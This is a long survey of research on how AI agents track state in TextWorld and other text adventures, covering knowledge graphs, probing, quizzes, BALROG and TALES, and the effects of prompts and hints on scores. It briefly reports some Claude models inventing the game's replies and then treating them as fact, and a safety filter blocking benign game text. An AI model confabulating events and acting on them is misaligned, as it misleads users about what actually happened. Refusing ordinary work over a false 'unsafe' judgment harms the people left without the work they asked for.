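They then trained the agent on games without instructions, removing the text of the recipe, the message telling the player to check the cookbook, and the hint to pick up a knife before cutting. The agent's scores hardly changed. In another test they made the agent open the cookbook on its first turn, which put facts such as "apple, needs, cut" into its graph. That didn't help. The agent had the information it needed but had not learned to act on it.

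A short calculation shows how an agent can score reasonably well without the recipe. Suppose it picks up the right ingredient and then guesses, and that every possible direction is equally likely. At level 1, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right cut. If it does, it can go on to earn all 4 points, and if it doesn't, it loses the game with 1 point. Its average is 2 points out of 4, or 50%. At level 2, it also has to guess between the stove and the oven. If it cooks first, its average is

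1 + ½ × (1 + ⅓ × 3) = 2 points out of 5,

or 40%, although it wins only one game in six. GATA did better than this guesser at level 1, with 62.5%. At level 2, the only agent in the table to reach 40% was the one with the true graph.

The 2020 experiment reported only points. Tuli and colleagues point out that an agent that earns three of the four points in every game scores 75% without ever finishing a meal, so they also counted wins. At level 2, the original GATA models earned almost 40% of the points but won almost no games. A higher score on these games may therefore mean only that the agent has become better at collecting the early points.

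Tuli and colleagues also found two errors in GATA's published code. One added the reward for the next command to the reward for the current one, and the other mishandled the final step of a game. GATA scored considerably higher once they fixed these, so the 2020 figures probably understate its ability. The errors don't affect the finding about ignored instructions, because they used the corrected code for their own experiments.

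### The recipe as a formula

Their remedy was to give the agent the recipe in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. NEXT p means that p must be true at the next step, and EVENTUALLY p means that p must be true now or at some later step. If the recipe calls for a red potato, chopped and fried, the formula is:

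EVENTUALLY (player has potato) ∧ EVENTUALLY (potato is chopped) ∧ EVENTUALLY (potato is fried) ∧ EVENTUALLY (player has meal) ∧ EVENTUALLY (meal is eaten)

The sign ∧ means "and". Each part of the formula is a subgoal. The formula sets no order, and it leaves out helpful steps such as fetching the knife, which the agent still has to learn. After every command, a program removes the parts that have come true. Tuli and colleagues call this progression:

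| Command | Subgoals that remain |
|---|---|
| examine cookbook | has potato, chopped, fried, has meal, eaten |
| take potato | chopped, fried, has meal, eaten |
| fry potato | chopped, has meal, eaten |
| take knife | chopped, has meal, eaten |
| chop potato | has meal, eaten |
| prepare meal | eaten |
| eat meal | none |

The agent, called LTL-GATA, reads the remaining formula along with its graph and the game's text. Before it has the recipe, its formula is NEXT (cookbook is examined), which requires an agent in the kitchen to open the cookbook on its next turn. In larger houses, it first gets EVENTUALLY (player is in kitchen). It earns an extra point for completing a formula. If it breaks one, it loses a point and the game ends.

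The program uses the agent's belief graph, not TextWorld's own record, to determine what has come true, so errors in the agent's state tracking can make the checklist wrong. Tuli and colleagues also had to add "cookbook is examined" to the updater's training data, because the original data had no way to record that the player had read the recipe.

LTL-GATA did about as well at level 2 as at level 1, while the other agents' scores dropped sharply. It also won more games relative to the points it earned. At level 2, its win rate was about 82% of its share of the points, compared with about 60% for the corrected GATA models. When Tuli and colleagues stopped crossing off completed subgoals, the agent did worse than agents with no formulas. When they removed both the extra points and the early ending, it stopped opening the cookbook and fell back to GATA's level. Keeping either one was enough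 to prevent this.

Tuli and colleagues wrote a translator specifically for the cooking game's text, which turned each recipe into a formula, so the agent did not work out the subgoals for itself. The results show how much a correct, up-to-date checklist helps an agent that can't make its own. Tuli and colleagues also tried replacing the translator with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Given six examples, its largest version translated 93.2% of 234 texts exactly, while a much smaller version got none right. The formulas don't help the agent explore. At level 3, LTL-GATA beat GATA by a smaller margin, and both often failed even to find the kitchen.

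### Graphs as memory for language models

A graph can help a language model play even when the model could keep its whole conversation with the game in its input. *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4. After each reply from the game, the model adds new facts to its graph, deletes outdated ones and stores the original text alongside them. The paper compares this agent with otherwise identical ones that used other kinds of memory, such as the full history or a running summary. In a TextWorld treasure hunt with 12 rooms and 4 keys, the agent with the graph finished in about 50 steps, and none of the others finished. These scores average the best three of five runs, so they overstate how well each agent usually does.

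In another game, the player must return 11 misplaced objects to their proper rooms. The full history was less useful here because it still contained every object's old locations, which the agent had to filter out. GATA-GTP's delete edits remove those old locations from its graph.

The GPT-4 agent also outscored GATA and LTL-GATA on a version of GATA's cooking levels. This result is weak evidence about the value of graphs, since GPT-4 already knew a great deal about kitchens and GATA had to learn from practice games. By 2026, researchers were using several formats for an agent's picture of a text world. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists knowledge graphs, plain text and program code.

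One practical advantage of a graph over plain text is that ordinary software can search it. Anokhin and colleagues gave their agent an extra command, "go to" followed by a place name. A program then finds the best route on the map the agent has recorded, so the language model doesn't have to plan it.

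## Asking agents what they know about the world

An agent can win a text adventure without accurate knowledge of the game world, by carrying out a list of instructions or following the wall until it reaches the coin. Accurate knowledge doesn't guarantee success either. One agent received the true graph and still missed most of the points in the level-4 cooking games. Researchers have therefore tried to test knowledge separately from winning. TextWorld suits this because it keeps a record of the facts, which a program can turn into questions with known answers.

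### Questions that take some investigating

The first such test was QAit, short for Question Answering with Interactive Text, by Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*. The agent enters a TextWorld house that has no goal and no score. It receives one question and has up to 80 commands to find the answer. There are three types of question:

- **Location**, such as "Where is the can of soda?" The answer is whatever holds the object most directly, so a can inside the kitchen fridge is in the "fridge".
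- **Existence**, such as "Is there a raw egg in the world?"
- **Attribute**, such as "Is ghargh edible?" The generator makes up the object's name, so it doesn't help to know that apples are edible.

Attribute questions require small experiments. In the sample game, the player finds a red ghargh on a kitchen counter and tries to eat it. The game replies that the player needs to take it first, so the player takes it, eats it and answers that it is edible. To find out whether an unknown object is sharp, the player has to hold both the object and some uncut food, then try to slice the food.

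Yuan and colleagues trained small neural networks on this task by reinforcement learning, and then tested them on 500 new games for each type of question. The networks built commands from lists of actions, modifiers and objects, which allow more than 8,000 combinations in a typical game. In one version of the test, every house had the same six rooms, with the objects in new places. In the other, the map also changed, and had between 2 and 12 rooms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for agents that trained on an unlimited supply of games with Rainbow, the most elaborate of three learning algorithms:

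| | Location | Existence | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, same map | 2.7 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Agent, same map | 28.0 | 69.2 | 51.4 |
| People, same map | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing, random maps | 3.4 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Agent, random maps | 25.8 | 68.6 | 47.0 |
| People, random maps | 100 | 100 | 75 |

(Each figure for people averages only three participants.)

The existence scores overstate how often agents find the object. Suppose half the houses contain the object, and an agent answers yes if it has seen the object and no otherwise. It will be right in every house without the object, so if it finds the object in a third of the others, it scores 67%.

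Yuan and colleagues also recorded whether each agent had enough information when it stopped exploring. For location questions, this meant the object's name was in the text on the screen. The Rainbow agent met this condition in 28.0% of the games on the same map and 25.8% on random maps, and it answered all of those questions correctly. Its location score is therefore the share of games in which it stopped in front of the object. The network had no memory of earlier turns, so it could not have answered a question about a can of soda it had passed two rooms ago.

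On attribute questions, such as whether something is edible, the agents did no better than guessing in new houses. Agents trained on a single game got every training question right, but they had the necessary evidence less than 5% of the time. They had memorised the answers, so their perfect score did not show that they knew how to find them.

The questions are easy to answer once an agent has collected the evidence. In another experiment, a program followed a route guaranteed to reveal the answer and joined all the texts along the way into one document. An ordinary reading-comprehension network then answered 86.4% of location questions, 89.9% of existence questions and 93.2% of attribute questions. QAit therefore mainly tests exploration. It barely tests state tracking, because an agent can succeed by stopping at the right moment.

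### Reading facts out of a language model

A wrong answer may come from missing knowledge or from trouble expressing it. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking for the facts inside the network. They used a method called probing on BART and T5, two small language models of the time:

1. They trained the language model on 4,000 TextWorld transcripts, so that it learned to predict the next command and the game's reply. A perfect player had produced some of the transcripts, and two partly random players had produced the others.
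2. They froze the model and gave it a new transcript. For every word, the model computes a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words.
3. They averaged the numbers for every mention of an object, such as a chest.
4. They put a possible fact into words, such as "the chest is open", and used the same model to turn the sentence into numbers.
5. A simple classifier, the probe, took both sets of numbers and predicted whether the fact was true, false or unknown at the end of the transcript.

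The researchers trained the probe on labels based on TextWorld's record. They kept the probe very simple so that it could only read out what the language model had already worked out. For example, if the transcript ends with the player picking up a key from a chest, the language model has to work out that the chest is now empty, because the transcript doesn't include this. The "unknown" label covers facts the player has had no chance to learn. A separate model estimated which facts these were, so some of the labels may be wrong.

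The table shows how often the probe got all the facts about an object (or a pair of objects) right, and how often it got the entire state right:

| Source of the prediction | One object or pair | Entire state |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on general text and TextWorld | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART, trained on general text and TextWorld | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5, trained on general text only | 94.3% | 38.9% |
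| Network trained on TextWorld only | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Untrained network | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed since the start | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess each object's most common final state | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The baseline for the 96.9% is the 81.8% in the last row, which comes from a guess that uses no language model. The results for the entire state separate the models from the guesses much more clearly, and they also show how small errors add up. If a state had 20 objects and pairs, and the probe independently got each one right 96.9% of the time, it would get the whole state right 53% of the time (0.969²⁰).

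Most of the ability came from training on general text, since T5 did far better without any TextWorld transcripts than a network trained only on them. The probe was worst at directions, even though the rooms had the same layout in every game. For BART, it mislabelled 11.8% of facts such as "the kitchen is east of the bedroom", against 1.2% of facts about what is inside what and under 0.5% of facts about what is open, closed or locked. Li, Nye and Andreas suggest that a single command such as "put key in drawer" shows where the key is, whereas the model has to infer a direction by combining the room the player left, the command "go east" and the room the player entered.

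*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raises the main objection to probing, which is that a model may contain information without using it. Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether a model uses the information by editing its internal numbers. They did this on a different dataset, Alchemy, in which people give instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. They wrote two texts with the same starting description, one ending with beaker 1 being drained and the other with beaker 2 being drained. They then replaced the model's numbers for beaker 2 in the first text with those from the second. The edited numbers should have represented both beakers as empty, which neither text had described.

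After the edit, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 wrote made sense with both beakers empty. Without it, the figure was 37.9% for the first text and 29.1% for the second, so the edited numbers did affect what the model wrote. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as tentative evidence that the model had an approximate representation of the state, which seems right given that about a quarter of the instructions still did not fit.

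A poor probe result doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. On Alchemy, the simple probe recovered the entire state from BART 7.6% of the time, but a more powerful network recovered it 53.5% of the time from the same internal representations. BART and T5 also only read transcripts of other players' games, so the experiment tested whether they followed the story, not whether they could use that understanding to win.

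Researchers still use probes on newer models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains one kind of probe to detect whether an action is valid and another to read out each fact in the state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses probes to find a model's estimates of hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy.

### A quiz after the game

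With large language models, researchers can let an agent play and then ask it questions. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called Task2Quiz. All 30 of its houses are TextWorld games. The easy ones have 3 to 5 rooms, and the hard ones have 16 to 20 rooms and about 30 objects. By default, 40% of the doors or containers are locked, and some of the keys fit nothing.

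The agent first carries out several tasks in the same house, such as fetching a key from the canteen floor. Liu and colleagues chose the tasks to make the agent see as much of the house as possible. Their program creates one candidate task for each room and object the player can reach, and lists the other rooms and objects the player would encounter on the way. It then repeatedly picks the task that adds the most new rooms, objects and interactions, with rooms counting least, until the tasks cover everything.

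Agents take the quiz after the tasks. The program turns each fact in TextWorld's record into questions, so in(apple, kitchen) can become "Where is the apple?" or "Is the apple in the kitchen?" The 1,967 questions cover where objects are, which rooms connect and in which directions, which key fits which lock, and properties such as whether a box is locked.

Each question has prerequisites based on what the agent did. If the agent never visited the kitchen, the correct answer to "Where is the apple?" is "non-answerable". This is meant to avoid penalizing an agent for not knowing facts it had no chance to observe.

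Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, models that were about a year old by late 2026. Each model kept its full history of play in its input. They also gave the last three models each of three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM, which store selected or summarised information. Some of the results were:

| Model | Memory | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
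| GPT-5.1 | full history | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | full history | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | full history | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | Mem0 | 39.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | full history | 34.4% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | A-MEM | 18.3% | 60.3% |

The agent that completed the most tasks had one of the lower quiz scores, and the agent with the highest quiz score completed fewer than one task in five. GLM-4.6 with its full history completed every task in the easy houses and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment.

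The rule about non-answerable questions weakens this conclusion. The less an agent explores, the more often "non-answerable" is the correct answer, so an agent that stayed in the first room and always gave that answer would be right about nearly all of the house. Liu and colleagues found that models often earned their points this way on questions about directions and connections. This may be why Qwen3-32B did so well on the quiz, and it may also have kept GLM-4.6's score steady in large houses. A fairer comparison would include only the questions that every agent had a chance to learn about, or count the facts each agent knew.

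The quiz is also a weak test of tracking changes, because its prompt is about the initial state of the game. Each task restarts the same house with a new goal, so an agent that unlocked a door has to remember that it was locked at first.

GPT-5.1 scored 62.5% on questions about locations, 45.7% on directions and 35.9% on properties. An agent can often learn where an object is by looking around the room, but it has to try a box to learn that it is locked. Liu and colleagues blame a lack of exploration more than a failure of memory, since agents that aim to finish a task quickly have little reason to open things they don't need. All of the memory systems lowered the number of completed tasks, and only A-MEM ever raised the overall quiz score, by less than two points.

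### Predicting the game's reply

A stricter test is to have the language model play the part of the game. It reads everything so far and the player's next command, then writes what the game would print. If the model has lost track of the key, its replies should sooner or later be wrong. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in five text environments, including TextWorld and ALFWorld. For TextWorld, they collected 40,000 runs by GPT-4o on 2,500 games, including failed runs, and trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write the game's replies. They tested the models on 200 other games.

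A prediction counted as correct only if its text matched the real reply exactly and the model correctly predicted whether the player had won. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 17.7% of TextWorld replies right and GPT-5 got 9.2%. With three examples in the prompt, they got 49.1% and 44.3%. The trained models got 70.6% and 70.5% on TextWorld, and over 99% on ALFWorld.

The TextWorld figures are hard to compare with the others for two reasons. In ALFWorld, the model received a full description of the initial state, including the contents of closed drawers, while in TextWorld it had to guess what was in any room the player had not yet entered. TextWorld also has many ways to describe the same thing. When the player examines a wooden door in one sample game, the real game describes it only as "a wooden door", but the model wrote that it "looks well-built". Exact matching counts this as an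 error even though the model had the state right, so it underestimates how much the models knew, as Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tested long runs. An agent played an entire game against Qwen2.5-7B instead of TextWorld, and the researchers then replayed the agent's commands in the real game. The table shows how often the agents succeeded:

| Agent | Real game | Against the model | Replayed in the real game |
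|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.4% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of seven agents | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |

GPT-4o-mini won every game simulated by the model, but almost a third of those wins failed in the real game. The model must have accepted commands that TextWorld would have rejected, or described things that were not there. Li, Wang and colleagues think this happened because weaker agents behave differently from GPT-4o, which produced the training data.

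The average of 91.6% is less impressive because the instructions in these games spell out the steps. In the sample game, they tell the player to open the trunk, take the old key, unlock the wooden door, and so on until the milk is on the stove. An agent can follow this list with little help from the replies, so a model that answered every sensible command with "Done" might also have produced many winning runs. The replay test would be a better measure of state tracking in games whose instructions give only the final goal.

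### Whether the knowledge guides the play

None of these tests shows that an agent uses what it knows. An agent might correctly answer that the key is in the trunk and then search the kitchen for it. To find out whether an agent uses its knowledge, researchers have to change what it knows and see whether its commands change. In the cooking experiments, the true graph helped a great deal, but adding the recipe to an agent's own graph did not.

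*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave language-model agents an exact simulator for some tasks, so that they could try out an action before committing to it. The agents often didn't use it when it would have helped, or misread its results, and sometimes did worse when they had to use it. (The study included no Claude or Gemini models.)

Information about the present helped more in an experiment by Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*. The experiment used three environments other than TextWorld. Two of them, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, are also text games in which the player has to find hidden objects, while the third, BabyAI, takes place on a grid. For each environment, the researchers wrote a program that records what the agent has seen and what remains possible. If an egg could be in any of ten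 places and the agent has checked four without finding it, the program gives each of the other six a probability of one in six. The agent can ask the program "where is egg" at any time.

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every agent did better with both this record and a tool that rejects invalid actions. Sonnet 4.6 already solved most of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so the record only made it slightly faster there. The record helped it considerably in BabyAI, which it found harder.

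To see what was responsible, the researchers removed the probabilities for unseen objects and kept only the memory of what the agent had observed. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the memory alone helped Llama and Qwen in some cases, but always less than the full record. In another test, the researchers made some hiding places more likely than others. Agents that knew the probabilities solved about as many tasks as agents that knew only which places were possible, but they found the objects sooner.

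However, the record also contained facts that a player could not know. In one ALFWorld task, Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, where the egg already was. With only the tool that rejects invalid actions, the agent searched the fridge, the shelves and the drawers until it ran out of turns. With the record, it asked where the egg could be and got a list of only the places where ALFWorld can put eggs. It checked the fridge, the countertop and the microwave, asked again, and then looked in the garbage can.

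## How prompts and answer formats change the score

The agent that found the egg in the garbage can had a record listing the places where ALFWorld can put eggs, which is help that no player gets. Many published scores involve some kind of help, usually in the prompt, the instructions that a language model reads before its first command. Other scores are too low for reasons that have little to do with the game, for example because the model writes its answers in a form that the parser can't read. Both problems affect the TextWorld scores in *BALROG*.

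### TextWorld in BALROG

BALROG, first released in November 2024, tests language models on six sets of games. Five take place on a grid and range from BabyAI, which people master in seconds, to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes them years. TextWorld is the sixth and the only one without pictures. BALROG lists navigation, exploration and resource management among the skills its TextWorld games require, but not long-term planning.

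Each model plays three TextWorld games, 20 times each, on differently generated maps:

| Game | Rooms | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure Hunter | 20 | highest difficulty level, with locked doors and containers |
| Cooking | 13 | up to 5 ingredients, with every optional difficulty switched on |
| Coin Collector | 40 | dead-end rooms, and a shortest path of 20 steps |

Some of Côté and colleagues' level-30 treasure hunts were probably easier than their level suggested. To guard against this, BALROG excludes any treasure hunt that a perfect player could finish in 20 steps or fewer.

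A game's score is the percentage of available points that the agent earned. Coin Collector scores can only be 0 or 100, while the cooking game gives partial credit. In the cooking game, the agent has 80 commands and cannot restart.

The cooking prompt gives the agent a lot of help. It lists and briefly explains the commands, such as "cook ... with ...", and gives tips on the rules, such as which appliance to use for frying, roasting and grilling. The tip to cut food before cooking it is unnecessary, since either order works.

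BALROG makes the games harder in another respect by showing the model only the last 16 observations by default. Fetching, cutting and cooking five ingredients can take 15 commands, not counting movement, so the recipe will usually drop out of view before the agent has finished with it, and the agent has to reread the cookbook. In Coin Collector, an agent that has searched for more than 16 turns can no longer see which rooms it tried first. BALROG reports that agents wandered aimlessly through rooms they had already explored and treats this as a weakness in exploration, but the short history probably contributed. The example commands in BALROG's published code also set the history to 16, but people who submit their own agents may change it.

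### The first results, and the leaderboard

In the first round of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.1% on TextWorld and GPT-4o scored 39.3%. Both figures have standard errors of more than five points, so neither model was clearly ahead. The appendix describes GPT-4o as the leader and Llama 3.1 70B, at 15.0%, as its closest competitor. That matches the published table only if the Claude models are left out. GPT-4o succeeded in one of 20 coin hunts (5%), so it must have averaged about 56% on the other two games.

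These models are long out of date, but their scores are useful for comparison. On the ten cooking games that Cui and colleagues use in TALES, GPT-4o scored 83.6%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94.9% there and 18.0% in BALROG. TALES gives less help in the prompt, but its recipes have at most three ingredients, and it allows 100 commands, keeps up to 100 turns of history, and has no coin hunt. The choice of games and the length of the history evidently mattered more than BALROG's advice about the stove.

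Google's Gemini 1.5 models scored 0% on TextWorld in BALROG because the researchers could not finish the tests and entered a zero. Google's interface often returned no answer because it classed the game's text as "unsafe", so the score doesn't show whether the models could play. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21.0% over all six sets of games, and would have averaged about 25% without the TextWorld zero.

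The official BALROG leaderboard ranks systems by their average progress across all six sets of games, so a system's rank is a poor guide to how well it plays TextWorld. An entry can be a new model, which by default plays without examples or any special strategy, or an "agentic strategy", which adds something to an existing model, such as a planning step. A check mark means that the BALROG team had access to the system and could reproduce the result, and a separate mark means that the entry's code is open. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also publishes BALROG scores, but it copies them from the official leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm its results.

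Researchers still use the leaderboard as a reference point. For example, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (August 2026) compares its own agents with leaderboard results where these are available. Any such comparison mixes differences between models with differences in the instructions and software around them.

### What each hint takes away

To measure the effect of the prompt alone, Cui and colleagues ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the ten TALES cooking games with five different prompts. In their own prompt, which is very short, they tell the model that it is playing a text-based game and should aim for the highest score, ask for a single short phrase per turn, and suggest the command "help" if it gets stuck. They took the other four from BALROG; Intelligent Go-Explore, a language-model version of the Go-Explore algorithm; AgentBoard, another benchmark for agents; and verl-agent, a framework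 for training agents by reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | Command templates | Rules of the game | Admissible commands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALES | no | no | no | 18% |
| BALROG | yes | yes | no | 28% |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | yes | yes | no | 28% |
| AgentBoard | yes | no | no | 32% |
| verl-agent | no | no | yes | 39% |

Each kind of hint removes a different part of the task.

**Command templates** list the verbs the parser accepts, so the agent doesn't have to discover them. An agent given "cook ... with ..." doesn't waste turns on "put carrot in pan", but it still has to decide what to cook and where. In TextWorld, "help" prints the same list, so the agent could get it by using one of its 100 commands. If a model's score nearly doubles when the list is provided, the model probably wasn't using "help", or wasn't using the list well.

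When the prompt includes the game's rules, the agent doesn't have to learn how the world works. Without them, it has to guess that the barbecue is for grilling, or find out by using it and risk losing the game.

A list of **admissible commands** contains only what is possible at that moment, so the agent no longer has to remember, for example, that it put down the knife. Even choosing at random from such a list earned some points in the 2019 competition's games. The list can still include fatal mistakes, such as frying a carrot that should be roasted, because the game allows them.

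Cui and colleagues call the first two kinds domain information, which an agent could discover by exploring. The list of admissible commands is privileged information, because the engine computes it and players can't get it by typing any command. They object to putting either kind in the prompt without disclosing it, since discovering such information is a large part of what makes a text adventure hard.

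The results show that hints can matter a great deal to a weak model, but not which hints matter most. Qwen3-8B scored lower with templates and rules (28%) than with templates alone (32%), though it is hard to see how true rules could have hurt it. The difference is less than half of one game out of ten, and the prompts also differ in wording. The experiment covers only one model. The strongest models already score 100% on these ten games with the bare prompt, so no hint could raise their scores.

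Hints raised Qwen3-8B's score by 21 points, but only to 39%, far below the top scores. This result doesn't support Cui and colleagues' claim that hints make weak models look almost as good as the best ones.

### Hints during training

Hints can also affect what a model learns. Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Qwen3-8B, one with no hints, one with the output of "help" in the prompt, and one with the list of admissible commands. They trained on generated games from TextWorld, ALFWorld, the science tasks of ScienceWorld, and TextWorldExpress, a faster reimplementation of many TextWorld games with a stricter parser. They tested each version on games outside the training set and averaged the results over three runs.

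Giving an agent extra information, such as a list of admissible commands, can reportedly inflate its success rate by up to 60%. The list produced large gains in TextWorldExpress and ALFWorld but no similar improvement in TextWorld, and it made the agent worse in ScienceWorld.

Cui and colleagues give two reasons why listing the available actions can hurt a model's performance. Both TextWorld and ScienceWorld have many actions that make the task impossible to finish, and a list doesn't distinguish these from harmless ones. In ScienceWorld, the list can also become so long that it fills the model's input with useless text. Training with the list took about 54 hours per run instead of 22.

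The output of "help" was a more reliable aid, improving results in every set except TextWorldExpress, where "help" only repeats the goal. This fits the idea that general knowledge of how a game works carries over to new games better than a list that changes at every turn.

Cui and colleagues conclude that researchers should not train agents with privileged information, because the agents may come to rely on it. Their results are consistent with this, but a more direct test would be to train an agent with the list and then take it away. The list helped in TextWorld before training (18% to 39%) but gave no similar benefit during training, which suggests that a hint's effect may differ between the two settings.

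### When the answer comes in the wrong form

Unlike hints, the required answer format can make a good player score badly. TALES sends the model's response to the game unchanged, which works if the model writes only a command such as "open mailbox".

Several Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often did not stop after writing a command. They made up the game's reply, wrote their next command, and so on, sometimes as far as an invented ending. At the start of Zork, for example, such a model might write the command to open the mailbox, then make up an exchange in which it takes the leaflet and walks into the house. The game would receive all of this as a single command, while the model would go on as if it were in the house with the leaflet. Cui and colleagues found that the models later treated what they had made up as fact.

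Of 1,100 responses by Claude Opus 4.8 in hand-written games, about as many as in eleven full runs of 100 commands, 478 (43%) were imagined continuations. On matching games, the model's average peak score was 5.3% without a fix and 38.9% with it. These games must have been easier than most, since the same model averages 17.3% over all 54 hand-written games in TALES. The 5.3% score alone would have suggested that Opus 4.8 could hardly play at all.

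The fix is an action tool. One extra sentence in the prompt tells the model to submit each command by calling a function, and only the text inside that call goes to the game. To check that the tool doesn't give an unfair advantage, Cui and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't need it, both ways:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | TextWorld | Hand-written games | All of TALES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100.0 | 16.2 | 60.4 |
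| With the tool | 100.0 | 17.8 | 61.2 |

The differences are about the size of the normal variation between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 went back to playing without the tool.

Cui and colleagues could instead have kept the first command of each response and deleted the rest. They rejected this because they think repairing a model's output favours that model. But the tool has much the same effect and only some models get it, so the difference is fairly small. They also criticise other benchmarks for making agents work through function calls and similar formats, which can make it unclear whether an agent failed at the task or at the format. Here, though, the plain-text format caused that confusion and a function call removed it.

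### Other suspiciously low scores

Format may explain why some other models in TALES have surprisingly low TextWorld scores. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, scored 37.1% on the ten cooking games, while GPT-4o, an older model without a separate reasoning stage, scored 83.6%.

The clearest sign that the score depends on more than ability comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B further on R1's answers. It scored 8.7% in TextWorld, while the original Llama scored 69.6%. The extra training more likely changed how the model writes its answers than destroyed its ability to follow a recipe.

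R1's mistakes are also consistent with a format problem. Cui and colleagues count how often each agent repeats a command that has already failed or tries to use something that isn't there. Across the whole suite, R1 averaged 21.4 such failures per game, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had a similar TextWorld score of 29.7%, averaged 81.4. A format problem could explain R1's low count, because an agent whose responses are long and different each time would rarely repeat a failed command exactly. But the count would also be low if R1 often ruined an ingredient early and ended the game.

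Both DeepSeek models also played with their reasoning capped at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.0% under the same cap, so the cap doesn't rule out a high score, but it may do more harm to models that normally reason at length.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a similar puzzle. It scored 35.5% in TextWorld, far below the 94.9% of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Format is therefore a plausible explanation for these scores, but they don't prove it. Cui and colleagues have published the records of 47,022 runs, so researchers could settle the question by counting how many of R1's responses contained anything besides one command. Until someone does, R1's 37.1% is weak evidence about its planning or state tracking.

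### The dispute over scaffolds

Researchers disagree about whether a test of agents should include scaffolds, their term for anything added around a model, such as advice in the prompt, a memory, a planning step or a list of commands.

Some researchers prefer to test the bare model. *TextQuests* does so with the classic Infocom games because this gives a more direct measure of the language model that drives an agent. In its tests, clues raised GPT-5's progress through the games from 37.8% to 70.0% and Grok 4's from 31.2% to 61.4%. If one research team gave clues and another didn't, the difference between their scores would mostly reflect the clues.

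Clues widened GPT-5's lead over Grok 3 mini from 15 points to 38. The worry that hints hide differences between models therefore applies mainly to easy games, such as the TextWorld cooking games, where the best models have no room to improve.

The opposing view is that nobody uses a bare model as an agent. People who build agents give them instructions, notes and tools, and want to know how well the whole system works. BALROG is closer to this view, since it defines an agent as a model together with a prompting strategy and invites people to submit new strategies. The blogger behind Entropic Thoughts, who runs a private benchmark of text adventures, goes further and says that most models need a guiding prompt to make progress at all, because without one they quickly fixate on some insignificant part of the game. The blog's prompt includes the model's reasoning from the previous turn and asks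 about its goals and unsolved puzzles.

Scores on a bare test also depend on what the model is allowed to remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an example from a benchmark in which agents have to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that let it carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9%, at a lower reasoning effort and a lower cost, with a scaffold that preserved its own reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. According to ARC Prize, the second scaffold added no information about the environments. BALROG's limit of 16 observations may also have held back its agents by restricting what they could remember.

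Scaffolds differ in where their information comes from. A memory or a set of notes contains only what the agent has seen or worked out, so the agent still has to explore and learn the rules. A list of admissible commands comes from the engine and does part of the agent's work. Tips such as BALROG's fall in between, because the agent could have discovered them but didn't have to. A score from an agent with good notes can still be evidence that the whole system tracks state, though not that the model does so alone. A score from an agent that reads the engine's list is weak evidence of state tracking by either the system or the model.

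Cui and colleagues use a bare prompt, but they write that their aim is less to limit scaffolds than to have researchers document them better. They designed TALES so that others can add memory, planning or retries and measure the gain over the bare model. If a heavily scaffolded agent solved the hand-written games, they say, the informative number would be its improvement over that baseline.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* automatically rewrites an agent's scaffold, picks the version that does best on validation games, and tests it on new ones, including new TextWorld games. It also runs the same model with the original hand-made scaffold, so readers can see how much the rewriting added. Readers can't make a similar comparison for the Entropic Thoughts benchmark, because its author keeps the details of the prompt secret, arguing that public benchmarks produce amazing results that need a counterweight.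 Secrecy may protect a test from models that have learned to do well on it, but it also prevents anyone else from measuring how much the prompt affects the score.

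## TALES: scores and failures of language models up to December 2026

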